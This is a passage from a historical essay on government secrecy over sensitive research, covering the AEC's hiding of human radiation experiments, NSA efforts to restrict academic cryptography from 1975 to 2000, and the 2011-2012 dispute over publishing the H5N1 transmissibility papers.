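Officials have since made the doctrine harder to use on private work. Under Department of Energy rules issued in 1998, only the secretary or deputy secretary can determine that privately generated information is restricted data, and must do so personally and in writing. The first such decision came in June 2001 and concerned a laser process for separating isotopes. The rules also bar officials from classifying information when there is significant doubt about the need to do so. Quist questions whether the Atomic Energy Act allows that discretion, since under the act the information is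 already secret.

### Human radiation experiments

When the AEC took over in January 1947, it inherited reports on patients whom doctors had injected with plutonium to study how the body distributes and excretes it. A month earlier, Hymer Friedell, a former deputy medical director of the bomb project, had recommended releasing one of the reports because it revealed nothing that the secrecy guidelines prohibited. An AEC declassification officer overruled him. *The AEC's Reaction*, a chapter in the 1995 report of President Clinton's Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, quotes the officer's reasons. The officer feared how the report's "coldly scientific" manner would affect the public, and also feared a "devastating lawsuit" unless documents proved that the patients had consented.

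In April the commission made this a general policy. In its memo, the commission told officials to classify as secret any document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", according to Deseret News' *Fear of suits, bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994). The declassification section also applied the instruction to routine checks on plant workers and to accidental exposures, according to an internal note of May 1947 cited by the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments. A colonel told the section's staff that only deliberate experiments needed to be secret.

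In July, directors at Argonne advised that releasing the plutonium reports would not harm the national interest. The commission still refused to release them, on the grounds that the injections had not been for the patients' benefit. A fuller 1950 report supplied the data for widely used plutonium safety procedures, but the public could not obtain it until 1971.

In 1947 the AEC's general manager also required that doctors in future experiments have some hope of helping the patient and obtain consent. The committee found that all seventeen earlier plutonium injections had broken both rules. It also found that the AEC then used these rules, which were meant to protect patients, to decide what to hide, since it could release only the experiments that met them. The rules hardly circulated, even among the commission's researchers.

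The committee's *ACHRE Report* concluded that AEC officials had publicly claimed to keep information secret only for national security, while privately citing public relations and legal liability. It also described outright denials that the AEC conducted human experiments, and a cover story for collecting the bones of stillborn infants. The committee accepted, however, that some secrecy had been justified, and that the government had rarely classified the existence of research on human subjects since about 1950.

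*Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (American Institute of Physics, 1995) quotes the committee's judgement that the radiation had probably done less harm than the initial secrecy and the later failures to deal honestly with the public. This was more a judgement than a measurement, since the committee also complained that agencies had often kept too few records for people to learn what had happened to them. Lawsuits were not part of the Atomic Energy Act's test for releasing information, but people who could not see the documents could not object to the reason for withholding them.

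### The Moynihan Commission

In 1997 a commission under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan reported on all government secrecy, including nuclear secrets. Its *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* describes secrecy as a form of regulation whose content and extent the public cannot know. About two million federal officials and a million people in industry could classify information. They carried out an estimated 3.6 million new classification actions in 1995, nearly 400,000 of them at the top secret level. Government vaults held more than 1.5 billion still-classified pages over 25 years old.

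The commission thought that so much secrecy weakened the protection of the secrets that mattered, because officials stopped respecting the system and leaked to win policy disputes. Outside nuclear energy, it found, secrets were simply whatever anyone with a stamp decided to stamp secret. It wanted Congress to pass a law under which officials would:

- classify only where they could demonstrate a need, after weighing the public benefit of disclosure, and leave the information open if there was significant doubt;
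- release information after ten years unless an agency certified that it still needed protection, and after thirty unless release would cause demonstrable harm;
- have no authority under the law to withhold anything from Congress.

It also proposed a national declassification centre and an independent office to oversee the agencies.

The important part of the proposal was its requirement that officials justify each secret. A statute alone was not enough, since nuclear information already had one and it was the broadest secrecy rule of all. The National Academies had made a similar proposal for nuclear information, urging "high fences around narrow areas", meaning strict protection for a few subjects and less for the rest.

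A witness who had appeared before the commission told Congress twenty years after its plan that most of its recommendations had never been carried out. Unredacted published the testimony. The classification system cost taxpayers almost $17 billion in 2016, according to the historian Shapin.

### Whether the law slowed the spread of weapons

Atomic secrecy could be defended as a way to gain time, even if it would not last forever. Warren accepted that other countries might eventually get the hydrogen bomb, but thought that the time before they did could be decisive. Wellerstein gives D'Agostino the most charitable version of the argument: if missing information makes a weapons programme slower or more expensive, diplomats have longer to stop it. He doesn't think this is crazy, but says that evidence for it is hard to establish. Even the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which strongly opposed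 secrecy, held back material on the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s. Withholding the material left its editors free to publish it later, while publication would have been irreversible.

Historical evidence suggests that secrecy played at most a small part in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. Wellerstein finds that access to written information seldom determined whether countries that tried to build them succeeded. Politics, cost, treaties, allies and sabotage mattered more. World History Encyclopedia's review of his book, *Restricted Data*, reports that the Soviet programme's main bottleneck was finding uranium. Soviet scientists used what the spy Klaus Fuchs gave them largely to check and coordinate their own work. In 1954 the American government itself began sharing reactor technology, which can help a country make weapons, and relied on safeguards to prevent military use.

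Warren's count of five countries is weak evidence that secrecy worked, because those other obstacles would also have kept the number low. The years after publication are also a poor test. India claimed a thermonuclear test in 1998 and North Korea in 2017, long after Morland's article appeared, but nobody can say how long either would have taken without published information. The law may well have added some delay and expense, but there is no good evidence that it kept any determined country from the bomb.

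Wellerstein also explains how reasonable officials end up keeping too many secrets. Releasing any single technical fact brings a modest benefit but could, in the worst case imaginable, have terrible consequences, so waiting seems sensible. When officials make the same decision about thousands of facts, they accumulate a huge store of mostly unimportant secrets and discourage people from discussing nuclear policy at all. He thinks this helped the American nuclear stockpile grow so large, because few people outside government knew its size.

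His doubts about the value of secrets apply less to software, because the code of a computer virus is itself a finished weapon, whereas a bomb design is of little use without materials, factories and experienced workers.

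## The NSA and academic cryptography, 1975–2000

Cryptography, the study of making and breaking codes, is more like software than bomb-making. Congress never made cryptographic ideas secret from the moment they were conceived, as it had with atomic ones. Until about 1970 it hardly needed to, because the National Security Agency (NSA) had a near-monopoly on serious work in the field. The agency intercepts and deciphers foreign communications and designs the codes that protect the American government's own.

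### What public-key cryptography changed

Two people using a traditional cipher must share a secret key before they can write to each other. If a thousand people want to correspond privately with one another, they need 499,500 keys, one for each pair, and somebody has to deliver every key safely. Armies and embassies could use couriers, but a bank could not easily do the same for customers it had never met.

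In November 1976 Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford, and his student Whitfield Diffie published a solution to the problem. Each person would have a public key, which anyone could use to encrypt a message to them, and a private key, the only key that could decrypt it. The next year Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found a practical way to do this, called RSA after their initials.

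Landau's *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* (1988) explains the arithmetic. The recipient picks two large prime numbers, p and q, and publishes their product n along with an exponent a. The sender turns the message into a number smaller than n, raises it to the power a, divides by n and sends the remainder. Because the recipient knows p and q, she can easily find a second exponent x such that dividing ax by (p − 1)(q − 1) leaves 1. She raises the encrypted number to the power x and divides by n, and the remainder is the original message. For example, if the primes are 3 and 11, n is 33, and a and x can be 3 and 7. The message 4 is raised to the third power to give 64, which leaves 31 when divided by 33. The recipient raises 31 to the seventh power and divides by 33, which leaves 4. It is easy to factor 33, but nobody knew a quick way to factor the product of two very large primes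 or had proved that no quick way existed.

In an internal NSA lecture in 1981, which the U.S. Department of Defense later released, the speaker explained why this sort of work worried the agency. If first-rate American mathematicians studied codes in public, foreign governments whose messages the agency was reading might learn from them and improve their ciphers. The speaker thought academics might also publish a technique that endangered American systems, though this was less likely. Such a discovery could have been expensive, because governments keep cipher machines for decades. Some American equipment dated from soon after the Second World War, and the agency was designing more to last until 2030.

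The lecturer also wanted to hide how good the agency was. Cynics asked whether it could break the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the cipher the government adopted for civilian use in 1977. The lecturer answered, "I don't know; if I did I wouldn't tell you." Opponents would have learned an upper limit on the agency's skill from a "no" and a lower limit from a "yes". So revealing only whether a capability existed could harm the agency.

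But the agency was also responsible for protecting communications, and good public ciphers would help with that. A 1981 contractor's report for the NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, argued that the growing vulnerability of civilian networks might itself threaten national security. RSA, a public-key system, went on to protect most encrypted internet traffic, though the NSA lecturer had doubted that public keys would matter much either way. The lecturer objected that the keys were long, the procedures were clumsy, and an impostor could send you his own key while pretending to be somebody else.

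### Grants and the Meyer letter

The government paid for nearly all serious academic research on cryptography, much of it through the National Science Foundation, and this gave the NSA a chance to influence the research. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) traces the contacts between the two agencies from 1975, when a researcher with a foundation grant asked whether only the NSA had authority to fund cryptography. The foundation's lawyers found no basis for thinking so. In 1977 two NSA officials visited the foundation to discuss coordination, and a programme officer agreed to send them cryptography proposals for comment, but the foundation would not accept advice against funding a proposal unless the NSA gave reasons.

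The NSA had also reviewed and approved the proposal for the funding that Rivest used to develop RSA. According to an internal NSA history quoted in Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014), the wording "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat". Proposals describe research that hasn't been done yet, so reviewing them is a poor way to catch unexpected results.

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, giving only his home address, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. The institute had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a conference at Cornell University where his group would present more. Meyer warned that articles on encryption fell under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which control exports of weapons and technical data about them, and that the researchers and the institute might be prosecuted. Reporters at *Science* discovered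 that he worked for the NSA. Admiral Bobby Inman, who had just become the agency's director, denied that it had tried to suppress research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own initiative. But Meyer had been arguing inside the agency for using the arms rules in this way.

Hellman had already asked the NSA which areas of research he should avoid, and its staff would not tell him. A list of forbidden topics would have shown which ones were worth studying, but without one he could not cooperate even if he wanted to. He now asked Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, whether he and his students could go on publishing. Schwartz concluded that they could, because neither the Atomic Energy Act nor the president's order on classified information applied, and a prosecution under the arms-export law might not survive a First Amendment challenge. He added that Stanford would defend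 them in court, but that if they lost, they would have to pay any fine and serve any prison sentence themselves.

The employee's private letter kept two of Hellman's students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, from presenting their own research. Schwartz advised them not to speak, because the university might find it harder to justify paying their legal bills and a long case would hurt a young researcher more than a tenured professor. They wanted to speak anyway, but changed their minds after talking to their families. On 10 October they stood on the stage while Hellman presented their work, and the government did nothing. By 1980, according to Technology's Stories' *Regulating Contested Reality*, the Justice Department had concluded that applying the arms rules to publications was unconstitutional.

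### Secrecy orders on inventions

The government had firmer legal power over patents. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office must impose secrecy on an application if a defence agency asks. In October 1977 a foundation affiliated with the University of Wisconsin applied for a patent on an encryption device by George Davida, a computer scientist at its Milwaukee campus. Six months later Davida learned that he could face two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he disclosed how the device worked to anyone but federal agents. The notice gave no reason, end date or way to appeal. Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler they planned to sell.

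Davida protested, the university's chancellor complained to the National Science Foundation, and newspapers took up the story. The government withdrew Davida's order in June 1978 and the scrambler order that October. Officials called the Davida order a "bureaucratic snafu". Both inventors got relief by attracting publicity, which a more obedient or less well-connected inventor might not have managed. By the late 1980s the Patent Office was issuing about 350 new secrecy orders a year and receiving about fifty petitions for relief.

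Landau describes a stranger case from 1987. Shamir and two colleagues at the Weizmann Institute in Israel had devised a way for a person to prove her identity without revealing any information that an impostor could reuse. They applied for an American patent in July 1986 and spent the summer lecturing on the work, including at a mathematics congress in Berkeley. The following January, at the US Army's request, the Patent Office ordered them to keep the work secret, warn every American who had heard about it, and list every foreigner who had. American computer scientists and a *New York Times* reporter telephoned the NSA, and the order was lifted within two days. The NSA would not comment, but Shamir credited it with getting the order removed. Unlike the Army's reviewers, the NSA's cryptologists knew that the work was already public and that keeping it secret was therefore pointless.

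### Inman's campaign

Inman asked a panel of senior NSA staff what to do about academic cryptography. Some wanted to do nothing, because any public argument would alert foreign governments to weaknesses in their ciphers and encourage them to buy better ones. The other options were new legislation and voluntary restraint. Inman tried legislation first. His lawyers drafted a bill for a board that could restrict sensitive cryptographic material for up to five years, with prison for offenders. It was the nearest thing to an Atomic Energy Act for cryptography. The government used that act against *The Progressive* in 1979. Congress and the Carter administration were trying to reduce the Pentagon's control over commerce, and the bill made no progress.

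Inman also went to California to find out why young academics cared so much about codes. At Berkeley he spent an hour with a hostile group of professors without making progress. Then the vice chancellor, Michael Heyman, asked his colleagues how they would deal with the danger if the admiral was telling the truth about it, and they began discussing compromises. At Stanford and elsewhere, Inman learned that researchers expected businesses to need encryption that the government would not provide, a problem his agency had not noticed.

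In January 1979 Inman gave the first public speech by an NSA director. He said that while others worried the government had too much power over private cryptography, "in candor, my concern is that the government has too little". He defended secrecy in an unusual way, by disclosing that the NSA had a problem, and roughly what it was, while withholding the evidence anyone would have needed to judge how serious it was.

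In the summer of 1980 the NSA wrote to the National Science Foundation about grant proposals from Adleman and Rivest. The NSA thought that publishing the likely results would damage national security, and it offered to discuss funding the work itself. Adleman protested because he feared that his research would be classified. The White House eventually decided that both agencies would fund cryptography. The foundation's grant required Adleman to show it any results that might need classification and to delay publishing them for up to sixty days while officials decided whether to classify them. MIT objected to the same clause in Rivest's grant because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to colleagues for comment. The university negotiated different wording, and Rivest got his money in September 1981.

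### Voluntary prepublication review

The Berkeley professors had asked for an impartial mediator. The American Council on Education, an association of universities, took on the role and in 1980 set up a Public Cryptography Study Group with money from the National Science Foundation. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The group did not seek security clearances for its members, so it had to accept the need for some secrecy as a working hypothesis. It rejected compulsory review partly because it could not assess that need.

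Their 1981 report recommended a trial of voluntary prepublication review. Authors would send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would reply promptly and explain, as far as it could, any cuts or delays it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to five reviewers, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and publishers could ignore the result. Hellman supported the plan.

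Davida, a member, dissented. He thought nobody could reliably separate basic mathematics from knowledge useful against a real system, and that a voluntary scheme might lead to a compulsory one. He also thought the weak defences of private computers endangered the country more than anything academics might publish. He argued that the NSA's continued effectiveness depended on progress in open research.

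The NSA asked for very few changes. Landau counts 35 papers submitted by 1982 and reports that the agency requested changes to two. Wallerstein counts about 46, of which the agency flagged two, and reports that everyone involved was satisfied. By January 1988, researchers had submitted more than 500 papers. The agency no longer gave exact figures, but said it had asked for changes in "a small number", and at least one researcher left a paper unpublished at its request. These figures cover only people who chose to take part, and don't account for topics that researchers avoided. Still, neither side's main fear came true. Computer scientists did not find the agency suppressing their field, and Landau observes that the NSA had a convenient way to find out what its competitors were doing.

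Wallerstein thought the scheme would be hard to copy. Cryptography then had a few dozen active researchers, who mostly knew each other and published fewer than a hundred papers a year. The NSA, which reviewed the papers, understood the subject as well as they did, and dangerous papers were rare. Gregory Breit's wartime committee on uranium papers had much the same advantages. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through, and that more would come as companies entered the field. It also disliked simultaneous submission, because other people would have a dangerous paper before anyone at the agency had read it.

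Sources disagree about whether the scheme ended. Inman told Stanford Magazine that it lasted about a decade and then "fell apart" as uses for cryptography multiplied. But the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes the procedure as still in effect and finds no long-term chilling of research. Both may be right if the NSA kept the procedure in place while fewer authors used it.

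Commercial pressure could block publication where voluntary review did not. In 1989 Merkle, then at Xerox, wrote a paper on new ciphers and hash functions (methods for computing a short fingerprint of a file). Xerox showed it to officials while seeking a licence to export a program, and decided not to publish. According to the *New York Times* story *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections*, company officials said the NSA had asked them not to, while an agency spokeswoman said it had no record of reviewing the paper. John Gilmore, a programmer who had received a copy from one of Merkle's reviewers, put it on the internet. Gilmore (1989), in *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available*, wrote that the agency had threatened to stop doing business with Xerox. Xerox executives denied that the company's dealings with the agency had decided the matter. Either way,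 the study group's appeal panel was no help to an author whose own employer had agreed not to publish.

Researchers have an interest in publishing their breakthroughs, just as intelligence agencies have an interest in suppressing them. Hellman later told Stanford Magazine that at the height of the dispute he had thought about his chance to influence society instead of asking what was right. He would still have done most of what he did, but he vowed never to decide that way again, because he might have been working on something as dangerous as nuclear weapons.

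### Rules for university research

The cryptography dispute was part of a wider alarm about Soviet use of American science. In 1982 a National Academies panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell, found that open scientific communication had contributed little to the loss of militarily useful technology. The panel warned that pursuing security through secrecy would discourage research and eventually weaken American technology enough to harm security.

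The Corson report recommended leaving university research unrestricted unless the technology met all of these conditions:

- it was developing rapidly, with a short path from basic science to application;
- it had identifiable direct military uses, or was a dual-use technology involving production techniques;
- its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term;
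- the United States was the only source, or other friendly countries that might supply it had equally secure controls.

Under the last condition, officials would have to test for independent rediscovery before imposing a restriction, whereas the Atomic Energy Act required no such test.

President Reagan turned the general approach into policy in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189. It said that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted", and defined fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish. If national security required control of federally funded research at universities and laboratories, officials were to classify it. That ruled out many informal restrictions on supposedly open research. The directive did not require private companies to publish anything.

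### The export fight

Although the government could not stop academics from publishing ciphers, it could stop companies from exporting them. Encryption was still on the list of controlled munitions in the early 1990s, and manufacturers usually needed special permission to export software with keys longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number. In 1995 a French researcher used about 120 computers to try keys and decrypted a message from the export version of Netscape's web browser in eight days.

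The NSA defended the controls in written answers to the *Houston Chronicle*, which appear in *The NSA Papers* (Abernathy, 1992). It said that it approved more than 90 per cent of the export licences referred to it, and that it knew of no American firm that the rules had prevented from making or using encryption at home. Both statements may have been accurate, but the approval rate covers only applications, so it leaves out products that companies weakened in advance or never built. A software company that wanted to sell the same version everywhere also had a reason to use the weaker encryption in the product it sold to Americans.

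In 1993 the White House proposed a compromise called the Clipper chip. It would encrypt telephone calls with a strong classified cipher, and a spare key held in escrow would let the police listen in if they had authority. Almost every written comment opposed it, but the government adopted it as a voluntary standard in February 1994. Few customers wanted the chip, and that year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could keep the encryption while defeating the escrow.

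The rules also applied to people who only wanted to publish. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department told him he needed an arms exporter's licence to post it online, and he sued in 1995. In *Bernstein v. United States*, Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in 1996 that source code is speech under the First Amendment, and later that year that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The Clinton administration moved most encryption to the Commerce Department's list but kept export controls on it. A federal appeals panel sided with Bernstein, two to one, in May 1999, but the full court set aside that ruling when it agreed to rehear the case.

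In January 2000, before the rehearing, the government let companies export retail encryption of any strength to most countries after a single technical review, and let people post public source code if they notified officials. Bernstein therefore got most of what he wanted without a final ruling from a higher court. The *Progressive* case had also ended without one. According to Landau's article *NSA’s Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015), the NSA had by then come to accept looser controls.

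The export controls probably kept some foreign messages readable for longer, though only the NSA could say how many. But in 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak export-grade keys that the controls had led to, and that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using them.

### Two secrets that others rediscovered

Researchers at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, thought of public keys before Diffie and Hellman did. In 1970 James Ellis showed that people could in principle communicate securely without sharing a key in advance. His colleague Clifford Cocks found essentially the RSA method in 1973, and in 1974 Malcolm Williamson found the way of agreeing on a key that Diffie and Hellman later published. GCHQ kept all this secret until December 1997, but outside researchers published the basic idea about six years after Ellis found it, RSA less than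 four years after Cocks, and the key agreement less than three years after Williamson. For the next twenty years, GCHQ's secrecy mainly hid the fact that its own staff had made these discoveries first.

The delay probably did little harm to commerce, since computers in 1973 were slow and few businesses wanted encryption. For the same reason, publication seems to have done less damage than the NSA expected. Inman told Stanford Magazine that foreign governments and others adopted the new ciphers much more slowly than he had feared, so less foreign traffic became unreadable. In 2014 he said that if he were deciding again, he would be more interested in how quickly academics could make encryption available to protect companies.

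Differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking ciphers, stayed secret for much longer. An attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the outputs differ. Some differences turn up more often than they would by chance, which gives clues to the key. IBM's designers knew of the technique by 1974, when they were developing DES. They chose the cipher's substitution tables, which replace small groups of bits with others, to resist it. At the NSA's request, they did not explain the choice.

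Outsiders noticed that the tables were not random. A 1977 report by the National Bureau of Standards records the designer's explanation that the design criteria had coincided with some classified ones and that the designers had agreed not to publish them. Many academics suspected that the NSA had planted a hidden weakness in the tables. They were wrong, but they had reason to distrust the agency, which had pressed IBM to shorten the key. According to declassified documents described by Stanford Magazine, the NSA wanted to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and the two settled on 56. This made an exhaustive search 256 times easier than with 64 bits. The NSA had also helped to strengthen DES against a secret attack, but it could not prove this without revealing the attack.

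Shamir and his student Eli Biham published differential cryptanalysis in 1990, about sixteen years after IBM had found it. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, confirmed that his team had known about it. He explained that the technique was powerful against many ciphers and that publishing it would have reduced America's advantage over other countries. Differential cryptanalysis probably stayed secret longer than public-key cryptography because few academics were looking for such attacks in the 1970s, while anyone who wanted to connect computers securely ran into the problem of delivering keys.

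This worked out fairly well for people who used DES, because the cipher resisted the attack whether or not they knew about it. Even the best version of the attack that Biham and Shamir found for the full cipher needed about 140 trillion chosen messages. But people designing other ciphers had no such protection. Merkle's 1989 paper, the one Xerox would not publish, proposed a cipher called Khafre and a hash function called Snefru, and Biham and Shamir soon used differential cryptanalysis to break versions of both. If anyone at the NSA had spotted the flaw when Xerox showed officials the paper, they could not have told Merkle about it without revealing the technique.

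## The H5N1 bird flu papers, 2011–2012

The NSA's voluntary review of cryptography papers relied on one agency that knew the field and could read drafts in confidence. Biologists had no such agency in 2011, when two research groups made a bird flu virus that could spread between ferrets. An American advisory board recommended that journals publish the groups' papers without the key details, then changed its mind three months later. Both papers were in print by the end of June 2012.

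### What the researchers found

The H5N1 strain of influenza first infected people in China in 1997. It spreads quickly among birds but rarely between people, and nearly everyone known to have caught it had been close to infected poultry. By May 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 604 human cases and 357 deaths, according to *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, a report to the US Congress (Gottron and Shea, 2012). The true death rate was probably lower, because doctors seldom test people with mild illness.

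Nobody knew whether H5N1 could ever pass easily between people. If it could, and it stayed as deadly, it might cause a terrible pandemic, but if it couldn't, governments could spend their money on more pressing threats. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid several groups to investigate, including Ron Fouchier's at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

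Both groups used ferrets, in which flu behaves somewhat as it does in humans. The groups worked separately and used different methods, and each produced a virus that spread between ferrets in separate cages. Kawaoka's virus did not kill the animals, and existing vaccines and drugs worked against it. Fouchier's virus spread less readily than ordinary seasonal flu. Neither group could tell how its virus would behave in people.

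Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and called it "very bad news", according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). The result's existence was then public, so officials could only argue about whether to publish the method.

### The first recommendation

Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* in the United States, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature* in Britain. Reviewers and editors recognized that someone might misuse the results, and the US government sought advice from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside scientists, lawyers and security experts. The board had ruled on only one earlier case, according to *Restricted Science* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye, 2014). In that case, in 2005, it quickly supported publishing work in which government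 scientists recreated the 1918 flu virus.

This time the board unanimously recommended that the journals print the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The NIH announced the advice on 20 December 2011. The government promised to build a secure system through which people with a legitimate need could get the missing parts. The health department endorsed the advice but had no power to enforce it. In 2005 it had tried to persuade a journal not to publish a paper on botulinum toxin, and the journal published it anyway.

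Board members explained their reasoning in an article reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They thought the world should know that the virus could adapt to mammals, so that governments could prepare in case it did so naturally. But they feared that a person, organization or government could use the details to make a similar virus, and judged the possible harm to be "of unusually high magnitude". They knew of no earlier recommendation like theirs in the life sciences, and compared their position to that of nuclear physicists in the 1940s.

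Fouchier's group replied in *Restricted Data on Influenza H5N1 Virus Transmission* (2012, reposted by the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy). The group argued that if health officials knew which genetic changes to look for, finding them in wild or farmed birds should prompt much more aggressive control of an outbreak. Officials would need the details that the board wanted to withhold.

The WHO also worried that restricting the results could discourage countries from sharing viruses. Flu research depends on countries sending samples of the viruses that infect their people and poultry, and both groups had received their samples through a WHO network. In May 2011, after years of difficult negotiation, WHO members had agreed that countries sharing viruses should also share in the benefits of the research. Gottron and Shea point out that some of the countries supplying viruses might have seen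 restricted results as a breach of that agreement and stopped sending samples, which would have left everyone less able to spot a natural pandemic.

According to Gottron and Shea, experts disagreed mostly about whether a pandemic that the research might help prevent was more likely than one it might cause. There was no accepted way to estimate either probability.

On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day moratorium on experiments that might make the virus spread more easily in mammals, and on work with the viruses they had already made. American agencies agreed to observe it. The moratorium eventually lasted about a year, according to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*

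### The Geneva meeting

The WHO brought together 22 people in Geneva on 16 and 17 February, including Fouchier, Kawaoka, editors from both journals, and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. Under tight security, they read full and redacted versions of both papers. Most concluded that redaction wouldn't work and that the journals should publish both papers in full after the WHO had explained the research to the public and experts had reviewed laboratory safety.

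Two participants did not support full publication: Paul Keim, the NSABB's acting chairman, and Anthony Fauci, head of the NIH institute that had funded the studies. CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) also quotes Peter Sandman, a consultant on communicating risk, who thought the meeting's membership favoured publication. He pointed out that many of those present were scientists and that the WHO wanted to protect its fragile agreement on sharing viruses. He said that how safe is safe enough was a question of values, which society should answer rather than experts "who have a horse in the race".

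He also thought the argument over publication distracted people from the finding. The papers had given scientists a chance to warn a sceptical public about the risk of a natural H5N1 pandemic, but most of the coverage was about censorship.

### The reversal

The board met again in closed session on 29 and 30 March at the government's request. Its members received revised manuscripts, unpublished data on how the virus was evolving in nature, and a classified security briefing. They voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further scientific clarification.

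NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the majority's reasons for supporting publication. The manuscripts no longer seemed to offer immediate help to someone planning harm, because neither appeared to describe a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The data might improve surveillance and help governments choose vaccines, and withholding information that could benefit public health might damage international cooperation. The majority added that Fouchier should leave out of the paper any further information he had that would let someone build a virus with both properties.

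The minority, reading the same manuscript, thought Fouchier's virus did spread through the air and appeared to be as dangerous as its parent strain, so they considered the data immediately useful for causing harm. They also doubted the benefits would come soon. H5N1 might evolve differently in nature, and officials who concentrated on the laboratory's mutations could miss more important ones. Existing surveillance was also too weak to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread.

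Some members later gave a more practical explanation for the reversal. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, said the government had led the board to expect a system for sharing the details selectively. In March officials told the board that legal and security problems made this impossible. According to GBH's *Bird flu studies mired in export control law limbo* (2012), the remaining options seemed to be publishing everything or nothing. Another member, Kenneth Berns, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that "they couldn't make redaction work", and that no agency would take on the job of passing details to people who needed them.

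The new evidence was probably a real reason too, since it persuaded even the six dissenters to support publishing Kawaoka's paper. But the arrangement the board had recommended in December was no longer available, so the board was not choosing full publication over it. In its official findings, the board listed the scientific and diplomatic reasons, then called for a mechanism to share sensitive results, but did not say that the lack of one had affected the vote.

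Michael Osterholm, one of the dissenters, complained about the meeting in a six-page letter to the NIH, which leaked on 13 April. He wrote that the agenda and speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred", though he did not suggest a sinister motive. He objected that the technical experts who advised the board did similar research and would be affected by its decision, and that nobody involved in frontline surveillance spoke, although the case for publication relied heavily on surveillance. He said the security briefing was one of the least complete he had ever heard and left out the risk that irresponsible scientists might repeat the work in unsafe laboratories. He thought officials had mainly wanted to get the government out of an awkward position.

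Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who had also voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, said that Osterholm raised "very valid points". Amy Patterson, the NIH official who received the letter, denied that the agency had slanted the agenda. CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) reports her reply that some of Osterholm's claims rested on misunderstandings and that he had not commented on the draft agenda when he had the chance. CIDRAP News is not a neutral source here, because Osterholm directed the centre that publishes it.

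Whatever the truth about the agenda, the NIH had a conflict of interest. It had paid for both studies, and its staff were choosing the evidence for deciding whether the studies were too dangerous to publish. The board's need for expert advice created a similar problem, because the people who best understood such experiments were mostly those who did them.

The US government accepted the new advice on 20 April. *Nature*, which had commissioned its own assessment of the risks, published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May and announced that in future it would not consider redacting key details or limiting access to selected readers. *Science* published Fouchier's paper on 22 June. Both papers had been on track for publication in mid-March, so the dispute delayed Kawaoka's by about seven weeks and Fouchier's by about fourteen. No one has publicly reported either paper being used to cause harm, but this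 is weak evidence that publication was safe, because the board had feared a rare catastrophe.

### Why redaction failed

The board made its recommendation before anyone knew how to carry it out. Legitimate readers might include a virologist in Wisconsin, a veterinary officer in Indonesia or a vaccine manufacturer in China. Somebody would have to decide who qualified, send them the details securely and make sure they told nobody else. *Science* and *Nature* both waited to hear how the government would do this before deciding whether to cut the papers. Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* reports that the security scholar John Steinbruner and his colleagues had studied a very similar scenario about five years earlier and had seen that the government would need such a system, but nobody had built one.

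No institution had clear authority over the whole case. One laboratory was Dutch, one journal was British, and the virus samples came from other countries. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* concludes that no authority was both able and willing to decide who should receive the details.

American law made it difficult to withhold the papers' details without classifying them. President Reagan's 1985 directive on fundamental research left officials to choose between open publication and classification. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* points out that classifying the papers was impractical because the groups had done the work in unclassified laboratories. But if a federal agency held the details without classifying them, anyone could request them under the Freedom of Information Act, which has no general exemption for sensitive but unclassified science.

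Basic research is normally exempt from export controls, but only while scientists share it openly. When the two groups reluctantly agreed to restrict their results, they lost the exemption, and both American and Dutch controls applied. Sharing the work with even a few trustworthy people was now illegal without a licence. For the board's March meeting, organizers had to get special export licences so that foreign experts could read the revised papers, and the experts had to return their copies afterwards.

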